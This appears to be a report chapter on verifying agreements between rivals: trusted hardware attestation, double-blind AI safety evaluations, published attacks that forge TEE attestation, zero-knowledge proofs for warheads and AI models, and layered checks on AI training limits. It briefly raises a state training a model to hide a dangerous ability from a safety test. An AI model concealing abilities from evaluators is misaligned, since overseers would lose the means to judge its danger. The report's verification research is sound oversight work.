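Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption are slow because the computers must work on data they cannot read. If rivals could trust one machine to read all the data and release only the agreed result, it could do the work at close to normal speed. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to stop anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or altering the code and data inside. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement of which software it is running, that someone far away can check before sending data.

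Chipmakers market these features as confidential computing, and developed them mainly for companies that rent cloud servers and don't want the cloud provider to read their data. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a larger one.

### Attestation step by step

Suppose states A and B want to learn which has more missiles. They agree on a short program that accepts two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. A owns the server that will run it, so B has to decide whether to send its number to a machine that A controls. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example about two millionaires to explain how attestation works.

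The process starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and signs messages with it. It also derives a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Every later check assumes that these keys can be trusted, so they are called the root of trust.

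When A's server starts, it follows a procedure called measured boot. Each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. The firmware measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the missile program. If A has altered any of them, at least one hash will be wrong.

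The chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the program holds in memory. The key stays inside the chip, which destroys it when the program stops. A's technicians can examine the memory modules, but they should see only scrambled data.

B then sends the server a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and the hashes. Without the random number, A could run the expected program once, save the report, and send it again after installing a different program. The report also contains a public key that the protected software generated when it started.

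B checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature, its own random number and the hashes. To know which hashes to expect, B builds the program from its published source code on its own computers. This works only if the same source code always produces an identical file, which programmers have to arrange deliberately. If everything matches, B encrypts its private number with the public key in the report, so that only the program it has checked can read it. A does the same before sending its private number.

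B now knows which program is running but still has to check whether the program is safe. If the agreed operating system allowed remote logins, for example, A could log in and change the program after B had checked the report. Trask and colleagues therefore use stripped-down systems with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and tight limits on outgoing messages. B also can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the chip's microcode, from source code, because Intel and AMD do not publish it.

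Trask and colleagues argue that the company operating the server and the company that made the chip would have to collude to deceive a user, so the guarantee is strong only for users who think such collusion is unlikely.

### Protecting an AI model while it runs

Leading AI models run on GPUs, so protecting the main processor is not enough. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe Nvidia's H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing. The GPU has its own key and produces its own signed report, and the GPU and main processor encrypt the data they exchange. A verifier has to check both chips' reports, because a genuine processor connected to an unprotected GPU would expose the model.

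In a 2023 blog post, Nvidia put the overhead of running a job in a TEE on an H100 at less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues still relied on that figure in 2026. Nvidia sells the chip, but even an overhead several times larger would be far smaller than that of homomorphic encryption, which slows a small Llama model by a factor of nearly 10,000. At these rates, a job that normally takes 100 seconds would take up to 105 seconds in a TEE and about 11 days with homomorphic encryption.

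That figure may not hold for the largest models, which need many GPUs working together. Each link between the GPUs then needs encryption, and even with it, an observer could learn about a model's design from, for example, the timing of messages. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of protected GPUs next.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

AI safety tests already need this kind of protection. If a company sees an evaluator's questions, the questions may end up in its training data, and the model will then score well without being safer. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but companies rarely hand over their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

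In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for sharing sensitive data, to try to solve this. Their design was meant to let Anthropic keep its model secret and the institute keep its questions secret. In the trial they used public stand-ins: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset.

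Each side first published a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented content. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. They could also check the attestation using services run by Microsoft and Nvidia. The real assets then travelled over encrypted connections to a protected server with an AMD processor and an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The server ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

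Trask and colleagues report that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Most of that time went to human steps, as the machines needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Two organisations could therefore jointly approve and run a calculation, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect real confidential assets. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

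Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights are secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, using questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

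Reviewing the code was harder this time because the code can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the protected area. In the Gemini trial, however, the model depended on Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all the code.

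AVERI had to trust Google in other ways too. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get the same hashes, because the build used private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and the test ran on Google's cloud. The arrangement should still stop the questions from entering training data by accident, which may be the most likely way for a benchmark to leak. It offers much less protection against a company determined to read the questions.

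According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, partly for cases where national security requires confidentiality.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have been breaking TEEs for years. In 2018 Jo Van Bulck and others disclosed Foreshadow, an attack on SGX that needed only software running on the same machine. It exposed data inside the protected area, including the keys that Intel's software used to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key could sign a report for a program running without protection. Intel issued updates and replaced the affected attestation keys.

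More software attacks followed, but the attacks of 2025 exploited a design choice that an update cannot easily change. To encrypt the very large memories of cloud servers, Intel and AMD left out a check that data are current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare the result to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone prevents the owner from writing a new line, the old line remains and still looks valid.

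All three attacks of 2025 used a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM's board cost under $50 and changed what the processor read from memory. WireTap only recorded the encrypted traffic and used recurring patterns to work out some of its contents, with equipment costing about $1,000. Both worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to the newer DDR5. Earlier estimates had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail needed less than $1,000.

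TEE.fail also affected AI chips. In some cases the researchers could extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. They then used such keys to run AI workloads on a GPU without any protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation. An inspector who relied on those reports could not tell what the GPU was doing.

The DDRop attack, published in September 2026, uses a board that costs $159 in parts to make selected writes to DDR5 memory disappear. Someone has to visit the server once to install the board, and the attacker must also control the server's main software. On Intel TDX, the researchers started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its recorded hash with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false hash. In the missile example, A could run a program that saves B's number and still pass all of B's checks. The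 effects on AMD's chips were more limited.

AMD's chips had other problems in 2026, and some of the new attacks needed no access to the hardware. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a server's operator run code inside a protected virtual machine. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious operator access all protected memory and forge attestation reports. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered two more attacks on SEV-SNP, one of which, Mior, also allows forged reports.

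| Attack | Year | Access the attacker needs | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Software on the same machine | None | Data and attestation keys from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Brief physical access | Under $50 | Power to read and change SGX memory; false AMD attestation |
| WireTap | 2025 | Physical access | About $1,000 | Attestation keys from SGX |
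| TEE.fail | 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel and AMD chips; false Nvidia attestation |
| StackWarp | 2026 | Control of the server's main software | None | Power to run code inside AMD-protected machines |
| Fabricked | 2026 | Control of the server's main software | None | Power to read and change AMD-protected memory; false attestation |
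| DDRop | 2026 | One brief visit and control of the server's main software | $159 | Power to read and change memory protected by Intel TDX; false attestation |

Manufacturers usually fix flaws that software alone can exploit. For example, AMD rated StackWarp as medium severity and released microcode updates in July and October 2025, before the details became public. But manufacturers usually treat physical attacks as out of scope. Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by citing a 2021 publication that had already placed such attacks outside what its memory encryption covers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD and Arm also consider physical attacks out of scope, and that defending against Battering RAM would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. Intel and AMD also called DDRop out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential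 computing defenses*.

This position makes some sense for ordinary cloud customers. Large cloud companies guard their buildings and would lose a lot of business if customers caught them attaching devices to servers. A customer who mainly fears hackers or a careless administrator still gets useful protection.

Attestation can also mislead a user even when every chip works as intended. The signed report identifies the software but does not reliably identify the machine the user is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could let a user verify a genuine server and then divert the user's data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The problem affects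 a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp. It would be worse for an arms inspector, who needs to know that a report came from a particular building.

### When the rival owns the machine

Rivals are the hardest case for this technology because the machine's owner may be the party that wants to cheat. A cloud company could lose customers by cheating, but a state that hosts a server could give its engineers as much time with the hardware as they need. De Meulemeester and colleagues list governments that compel access among the possible attackers. Their project took university and industry researchers and $159 in parts, so an intelligence agency could repeat it.

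A state can probably also do more than published attacks show. StackWarp affects five generations of AMD processors, and a state agency could have found the flaw years before academics did. A verifier can reject a machine that lacks the latest updates, but this only helps against reported flaws.

Suppose the chip's manufacturer and the server are both in A. Trask and colleagues rely on the operator and the manufacturer not colluding, but A's government may be able to give orders to both. The manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no real chip. A could then use that key to sign any report it liked, and B would see a valid certificate.

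Moving the server to B makes the problem more symmetrical but does not solve it. B can now open the machine and attach a device to its memory, so A has reason to doubt the reports. B may fear that the chip has a hidden function that lets A read B's data or switch the chip off. Chinese officials have voiced this suspicion about American chips. If both rivals trusted a neutral country's guards, that country could host the server and keep them both away from the hardware, but A's company would still hold the certification keys.

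How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. If B only wants to know which program A is running on A's own data, B reveals nothing and its main risk is a forged report. If B sends in its own secrets, the encryption must also protect them. An evaluator can write new questions after a leak, but a state that has revealed its missile locations may not be able to move the missiles in time.

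### Making the hardware harder to corrupt

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how states could check each other's use of AI chips, and list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. They think states could eventually overcome such problems, but that it will probably remain possible to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Existing chips that are too insecure may need replacing.

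Attacks on the memory bus require someone to open the server, so a sealed enclosure would help. Banks already keep important keys in small devices that erase them if someone breaks in. Protecting a whole AI server this way is harder, since it needs cooling, cables and repairs, and Baker and colleagues treat suitable enclosures as something engineers still have to design. Both sides would also have to watch the assembly, because an attacker could plant a device during manufacturing or shipping. They would then have to witness every repair. An enclosure does not protect against software-only attacks like Fabricked or against a dishonest manufacturer.

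To deal with the manufacturer, Baker and colleagues suggest open designs for a chip's security features, which experts from both sides could study. But B also needs to know that the factory followed the published design. Inspectors could take a chip apart, scan its layout and compare it with the design files, but Baker and colleagues list doing this comparison reliably as an open problem. The designs of leading AI chips are also trade secrets, so a company may not want a rival's inspectors to scan the chips. Baker and colleagues would limit the open designs to the parts that handle security, though a hidden function could sit elsewhere on the chip.

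A scan usually destroys the chip, so inspectors would have to choose a random sample. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and someone has altered 100 of them. If inspectors take apart 300 chips, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only one chip is altered, the chance falls to 3%. Random teardown can therefore detect large-scale cheating but will probably miss a single compromised chip, and one extracted key may be enough to sign false reports.

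The parties can reduce that danger by registering the public key of every chip and requiring a separate report from each. A cheater with one stolen key could then impersonate only one registered chip instead of a whole data centre. Registration does not protect against a manufacturer that helps to cheat, since the manufacturer may know the secrets of every chip it made.

A and B could also run the same program on two chips, one made by each side, and compare the answers. To falsify the result without detection, someone would have to corrupt both chips in the same way. For AI models, the comparison would have to allow small differences, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. But using two chips weakens secrecy, since both process all the data and either could leak it.

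Secret sharing avoids that problem, because each chip would hold only one share of every input and an attacker would have to break into both chips to learn anything. But the chips would then have to run a multiparty protocol, and most of the speed that made trusted hardware attractive would be lost. The slowdown would hardly matter for a calculation as small as the missile comparison.

Baker and colleagues also propose small computing clusters that both sides physically secure. Guards from A and B could watch the same room, and neither side could open a server alone. The parties could buy the chips at random from ordinary commercial stock, take some apart and install the rest. A manufacturer that wanted to spy on the cluster would not know which chips would end up there, so it would have to put a hidden function in every chip it sold and risk discovery by any customer. This seems the most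 promising arrangement for hostile states, but they would lose much of the convenience of remote attestation, which was meant to let each side check a machine without visiting it.

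## Zero-knowledge proofs of compliance

Trusted hardware leaves B relying on a chip that A may be able to corrupt. A could instead give B a zero-knowledge proof, which B can check by calculation alone, without trusting A's equipment. Such a proof convinces the party checking a claim (the verifier) that the party making it (the prover) is telling the truth, and it reveals nothing else.

### Twenty coin flips

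Suppose A claims to have software that can tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. A wants B to believe this but won't show B the software. B has recordings of both from its own territory. B flips a coin to decide which kind to send, and A has to identify it. If the software doesn't work, A can only guess and will be right half the time. B then repeats the test with new recordings. The chance that A guesses correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576.

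Cryptographers want such a protocol to have three properties. Completeness means an honest prover with a true claim will convince the verifier. Soundness means a prover with a false claim will almost always fail. Here a false claim passes one round with probability one half, and 20 rounds with probability about one in a million. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns only that the claim is true. B knew the right answer in every round, so it could have written out the whole exchange without A's help, and therefore learned nothing from it about how the software works. For the same reason, B can't use its record of the exchange to convince anyone else.

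A's secrets are safe only if B follows the rules. B could send a recording of a suspicious tremor in a third country without knowing what caused it, and would then learn something new from A's answer. More elaborate protocols prevent this by making B first prove that it already knows the answer.

### Commitments and short proofs

A prover, A, often has to fix its data before the verifier, B, asks about them. A can do this by publishing a hash of the data, called a commitment. If A later reveals the data, B can recompute the hash to check whether A has changed anything. A should add a long random number to the data before hashing. Otherwise, if A commits to a missile count between 0 and 127, B can hash all 128 numbers and see which one matches.

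A can also commit to a long list and later reveal a single entry. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which it publishes. If the list has about a million entries, A can prove what any entry was by revealing it along with 20 hashes. A state could commit to a list of its warheads this way and reveal only the entries that inspectors choose. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system for exchanging such data and tracking warheads, and stresses that the system would have to complement other verification methods.

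To prove that it ran a long calculation correctly, A could commit to every intermediate value and let B check a few steps at random, but B would probably miss a single false step among a million. Succinct proofs solve this with polynomials. A commits to a polynomial whose curve passes through all the intermediate values. The rule that each value must follow from earlier ones becomes an equation between polynomials, and a single wrong step makes the two sides different. Two different polynomials of degree *d* meet at most *d* times, just as two different straight lines meet at most once. If *d* is a million and B checks the equation at a random point out of 10<sup>18</sup>, a false proof passes with probability at most one in a trillion. Random masks hide what the opened values would otherwise reveal.

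A can generate the random point without B by hashing everything it has committed to, which produces a certificate that anyone can check at any time. But A could then try many false versions in private until one hashed to a point where it passed the check, so a one-in-a-million chance of error is no longer small enough. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate about 127 bits of security for *zkLLMPoT*, a proof system for language models, so a cheat would need roughly 10<sup>38</sup> attempts.

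### Matching warheads without seeing the design

Zero-knowledge proofs can also be physical. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mainly covered missiles and bombers, partly because inspectors could not examine a warhead without learning secrets about its design. One proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead but shows only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged the light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) argued that such devices are too complex for either side to trust easily, and proposed a test that never records the secret design information.

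An example with marbles shows how a zero-knowledge proof works. Alice wants to prove that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals are equal. Since he doesn't know how many marbles were there before, he can't work out how many she added.

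*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which the three published in *Nature* in 2014, uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into an array of detectors. Suppose one detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way, and a genuine warhead lets only 400 of them through. Before the inspection, and out of the inspector's sight, the host preloads this detector with 800 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,200. The host preloads every other detector to reach the same total, so a genuine warhead produces a uniform result with no image in it. If a fake lets 600 neutrons through, the first detector shows about 1,400. The difference is obvious because random variation is only about 35 counts, the square root of 1,200.

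The host could preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the test includes a reference warhead that the inspector has good reason to think is genuine. The host supplies two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. If the host prepared one set for the fake and one for the reference, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will pair them the way the host needs. The chance of this happening five times in a row, with new detectors each time, is 1 in 32. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

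Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, also consider a host that presents nine fakes alongside one reference. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector assigns the ten sets the way the host needs. If a mismatched test misses the difference 10% of the time, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A second round cuts this to under 4%.

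An honest host reveals nothing, because the inspector knew in advance that every detector would show about 1,200 counts with ordinary random scatter. A host that cheats loses this protection, since a mismatch can produce an image of how the two objects differ, which Philippe and colleagues consider a possible deterrent. Because the neutrons pass through the object itself, the test also avoids a weakness of multiparty computation, in which a party can enter a false number.

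### Laboratory tests

The 2014 results were computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues then built the system with bubble detectors. These contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, and they have no electronics to tamper with. Blocks of aluminium and steel stood in for warheads. When the test object matched the reference, the counts varied randomly around the expected value. The system clearly detected three fakes: one with the pattern swapped from left to right, one with a steel cube added and one with a steel cube removed. The evidence was weaker for a fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine object would have produced a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, and Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

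Fast-neutron measurements also distinguish poorly between isotopes, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with more easily available reactor-grade plutonium. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) therefore uses slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own characteristic energies. To hide the result, the host places a filter of secret composition in the beam and leaves it there while the inspector measures both objects. In tests with molybdenum and tungsten instead of plutonium, the method rejected objects with the wrong mixture after about five minutes of measurement each. A box disguised as a cylinder passed when viewed from the front but failed when turned by 45 or 90 degrees.

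This method records a detailed spectrum, which makes it hard to prove that no secret remains in the data. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) replaced the digital electronics with about 500 parts large enough to X-ray or take apart, only 15 of which carry the raw signal. Their circuit counts neutrons in two agreed time windows and discards the rest. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. They have not yet tested the circuit with plutonium or with fakes of the wrong shape. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) tested another approach, which uses a fast-neutron imaging system. They ran twenty laboratory trials,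 and the alarm rates agreed with their model.

These tests show only that two objects match, so if the reference is a fake, every identical fake will pass. Engel and Danagoulian would take the reference from a randomly chosen missile during an unannounced visit, reasoning that a state is unlikely to deploy fakes. In the scheme Goldston (2024) describes, the inspector picks some warheads from deployed weapons, the host picks others from storage, and all of them have to match. Someone still has to guard the chosen warheads on the way to the test, and that depends on seals and escorts rather than mathematics. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of another state's warheads under an arms control agreement.

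### Proofs about AI models

An AI company can commit to its model's weights, publish the model's architecture, and later prove statements about those weights without revealing them. The simplest such statement is that the committed model produced a particular output. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass through Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Each pass yields one token, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take over 18 days.

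The prover does nearly all of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the typical overhead of generating a proof at a factor of 1,000 or more, while checking one is fast. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, splits a model into layers so that many machines can prove them at once. The proofs for a 12-layer model take up only about 83 kilobytes, but a verifier must check every layer to get the full guarantee. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims its method can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with a proof of constant size.

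Proving that a model passed a test takes about as much computation as proving an output, because the company only has to run the model on the test. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor first decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable. The company then commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the company proves the model's score. Unlike in the double-blind trials on trusted hardware, the company sees the questions, so the auditor will need new ones next time.

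Liang and colleagues estimate proving times for a 512-token text of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers timed the main operations separately on made-up data and added up the results. The estimates also exclude the time to commit to the weights, which is about two minutes per billion parameters but is needed only once per model.

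Training is much harder to prove because it repeats a larger calculation many thousands of times, often with random choices. The Kaizen system (2024) takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and leading language models are thousands of times larger. *VeriLoRA* (2025) addresses the smaller task of proving that a company fine-tuned an existing model correctly.

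| What the system proves | System | Parameters | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through a language model | zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds | *DiFR* |
| Score on a 512-token test | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds (estimate) | Liang and colleagues |
| One training step of an image classifier | Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| One training step of an image classifier | ZKAudit | 3.5 million | 328 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
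| Training of a simple classifier with a privacy guarantee | Confidential-DPproof | 41,000 | 100 hours | Liang and colleagues |

Auditors could learn a lot from proofs of training if they became affordable. In ZKAudit, as described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the data, such as a check for a banned file, and receive the result with a proof. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof reveals the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

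### Cheaper checks

A company can avoid most of this computation if the verifier accepts weaker evidence. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the company commits to every internal value of the model during a run. The verifier picks one output value at random, checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, picks one of those at random, and continues this way back to the input. If the company secretly used a different model, some step on the path will probably fail the check. In tests that included Llama-2-7B, the method cut the company's computing time from minutes to milliseconds.

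A single check may miss some cheating, but a company that cheats regularly will face many checks. If each check has a 10% chance of catching it, 50 checks have an over 99% chance of catching it at least once. Repeated checks suit a regulator who can impose fines, but are less useful against a rival who needs to cheat only once.

The method also has a narrower guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues designed it to detect a substitute model whose outputs differ substantially from those of the real one. The more targeted attacks they tried also failed, but they have not proven that every attack would. The method isn't zero-knowledge either, because the company has to reveal the values along the path. For now, rivals have to choose between a slow proof that keeps the model secret and a fast check that exposes part of it.

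### Agreeing on what to prove

A proof of compliance is only as useful as the statement it proves. Suppose A and B agree not to train any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They have to decide whether the total includes abandoned runs, later fine-tuning, and the computing used by an older model to generate training data. They also have to agree on a starting point. Otherwise, A could secretly train a model for months, declare the result to be its initial weights, and truthfully prove that it then trained them for only a week. Requiring every run to start from agreed random numbers would prevent this, but it would also rule out building on existing models. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) demonstrates that proving an output fits the committed weights does not establish how much computing the company did.

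Rounding causes a subtler problem. AI chips round nearly every number, but most proof systems need exact arithmetic, so these systems check a copy of the model that uses whole numbers. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, point out that such a proof does not directly verify the exact output of the original calculation. They designed a protocol with two thresholds. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose result is off by less than the smaller threshold, and almost always rejects a result that is off by more than the larger one. If the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.1, a result that is off by 0.05 may be accepted or rejected, so the parties have to choose thresholds that make such cases harmless.

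Warhead inspectors face the same kind of choice, because no two genuine warheads are exactly alike. Kowitt and colleagues expect negotiators to settle the time windows, the length of each measurement and the statistical test in advance. That may be harder for AI, where rivals care about vaguer properties such as whether a model is dangerous. A rival can prove its model's score on a particular test, but both sides first have to agree that the test measures danger. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn their goals into concrete, checkable claims. It treats proofs as one of three complementary approaches to verifying those claims, alongside oversight and infrastructure.

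A proof also covers only the computation that the prover submits. If A trains a banned model in an undeclared data centre, its proofs about its declared models will still be valid, just as a warhead hidden in a bunker doesn't affect tests on the warheads A hands over. B needs evidence from sources other than A to find undeclared sites.

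## Checking a limit on AI training with several layers of verification

Suppose states A and B agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the model passes an agreed safety test. They have already settled which operations count. Each will check the other, and this example follows B's checks on A.

A training run of this size is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach the limit. At $30,000 each, they would cost $300 million.

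### Turning the promise into four claims

Baker and colleagues take their starting point from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that a state's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. A would declare its AI data centres and every large job they ran. It would submit the code, data and model weights for each job, but only to protected computers that report little more than whether A complied. B then has four claims to check:

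- A really did the work it declared.
- The declared work obeys the rule, so every model trained beyond the limit passed the safety test.
- The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
- A has no undeclared data centres large enough to matter.

If all four claims are true, A has kept its promise, unless it split a forbidden run in two. A could do half of the run in spare hours at declared sites and the other half at a hidden one, and each half might be too small to notice. Baker and colleagues would therefore set the threshold for each check at about half the size of the violation that B worries about.

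A cheater needs to evade only one check and will choose the weakest. If B would catch a violation of any one of three of the claims 90% of the time but would find a hidden site only 20% of the time, A will build a hidden site, and B's chance of catching A will be 20%. Spending more on the other checks would not raise that figure.

The safety test has a different weakness. Protected computers could run it on the exact model that A declared, but A might have trained that model to hide a dangerous ability. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that B may be unable to verify many important properties of a model even if every security problem is solved, because the science of testing models is still young.

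Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each is a set of methods that could, if fully developed, check all four claims without the other layers. One layer uses features inside the AI chips, two use devices outside the chips, and three rely on people.

### Records that the chips keep

A's own chips could record what they do. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only if it is running approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced the result. To stop A from deleting a certificate, the chip could also keep a certificate count that can only go up.

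B would learn more from this software than from any other layer, because it has access to all the code and data on the chip. For the same reason, it puts the most secrets at risk if the protection fails. A cheating party could attack the hardware, as researchers have done with trusted execution environments, or connect approved chips to others that keep no records. It could also disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output from another job.

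Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced some of the necessary features. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips, or the next generation, would withstand a determined state. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Four million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

The same features could make a chip slow down unless it regularly receives permission to continue. This would help against hidden sites, since smuggled chips would soon become useless. But if B issued the permissions, it could shut down A's data centres during a crisis by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could issue the permissions itself from a few known chips while B watches. B would then learn about unexpected requests but could not block them.

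### Taps on the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A network tap copies some of this traffic, which B could later compare with the work A declared. Engineers can add taps to existing data centres. They can also design taps for security from the start, which is harder with AI chips because customers mainly pay for speed.

The traffic contains valuable secrets, including parts of the model, and there is far too much of it to keep, since a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a solution to both problems. The taps send B only signed hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier, while A stores the data itself. B later picks some hashes at random, and A must enter the corresponding data into a sealed computing facility on its own territory.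 The facility checks that the data match the hashes and reports to B only what the two states agreed to disclose.

Neither state has to trust a chip made by the other. Several taps from different suppliers compute the same hash, so a corrupted tap's hash would not match the others. A also receives a copy of everything the taps send out and can recompute it, so B cannot use them to smuggle out A's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a similar device in more detail. The device removes hidden messages from the timing of signals and from the headers of data packets, and uses coin-flip protocols to generate random numbers that neither side controls.

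A cheat would try to move data along a route without a tap, such as a hidden cable or a radio link. It could also send data whose real purpose B doesn't recognise. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to show from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. The best place for a tap is between individual chips, but those connections are proprietary, carry about ten times as much data as the links between servers, and would need redesigning. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less data.

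Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which James Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024, place a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. An enclosure destroys the chip if someone tries to tamper with it. A FlexHEG could therefore block a forbidden run instead of just recording it, but B has to trust the enclosure when no guard is present. Cankaya doubts that engineers will soon build an enclosure that can resist a leading state, and also relies on guards and cameras.

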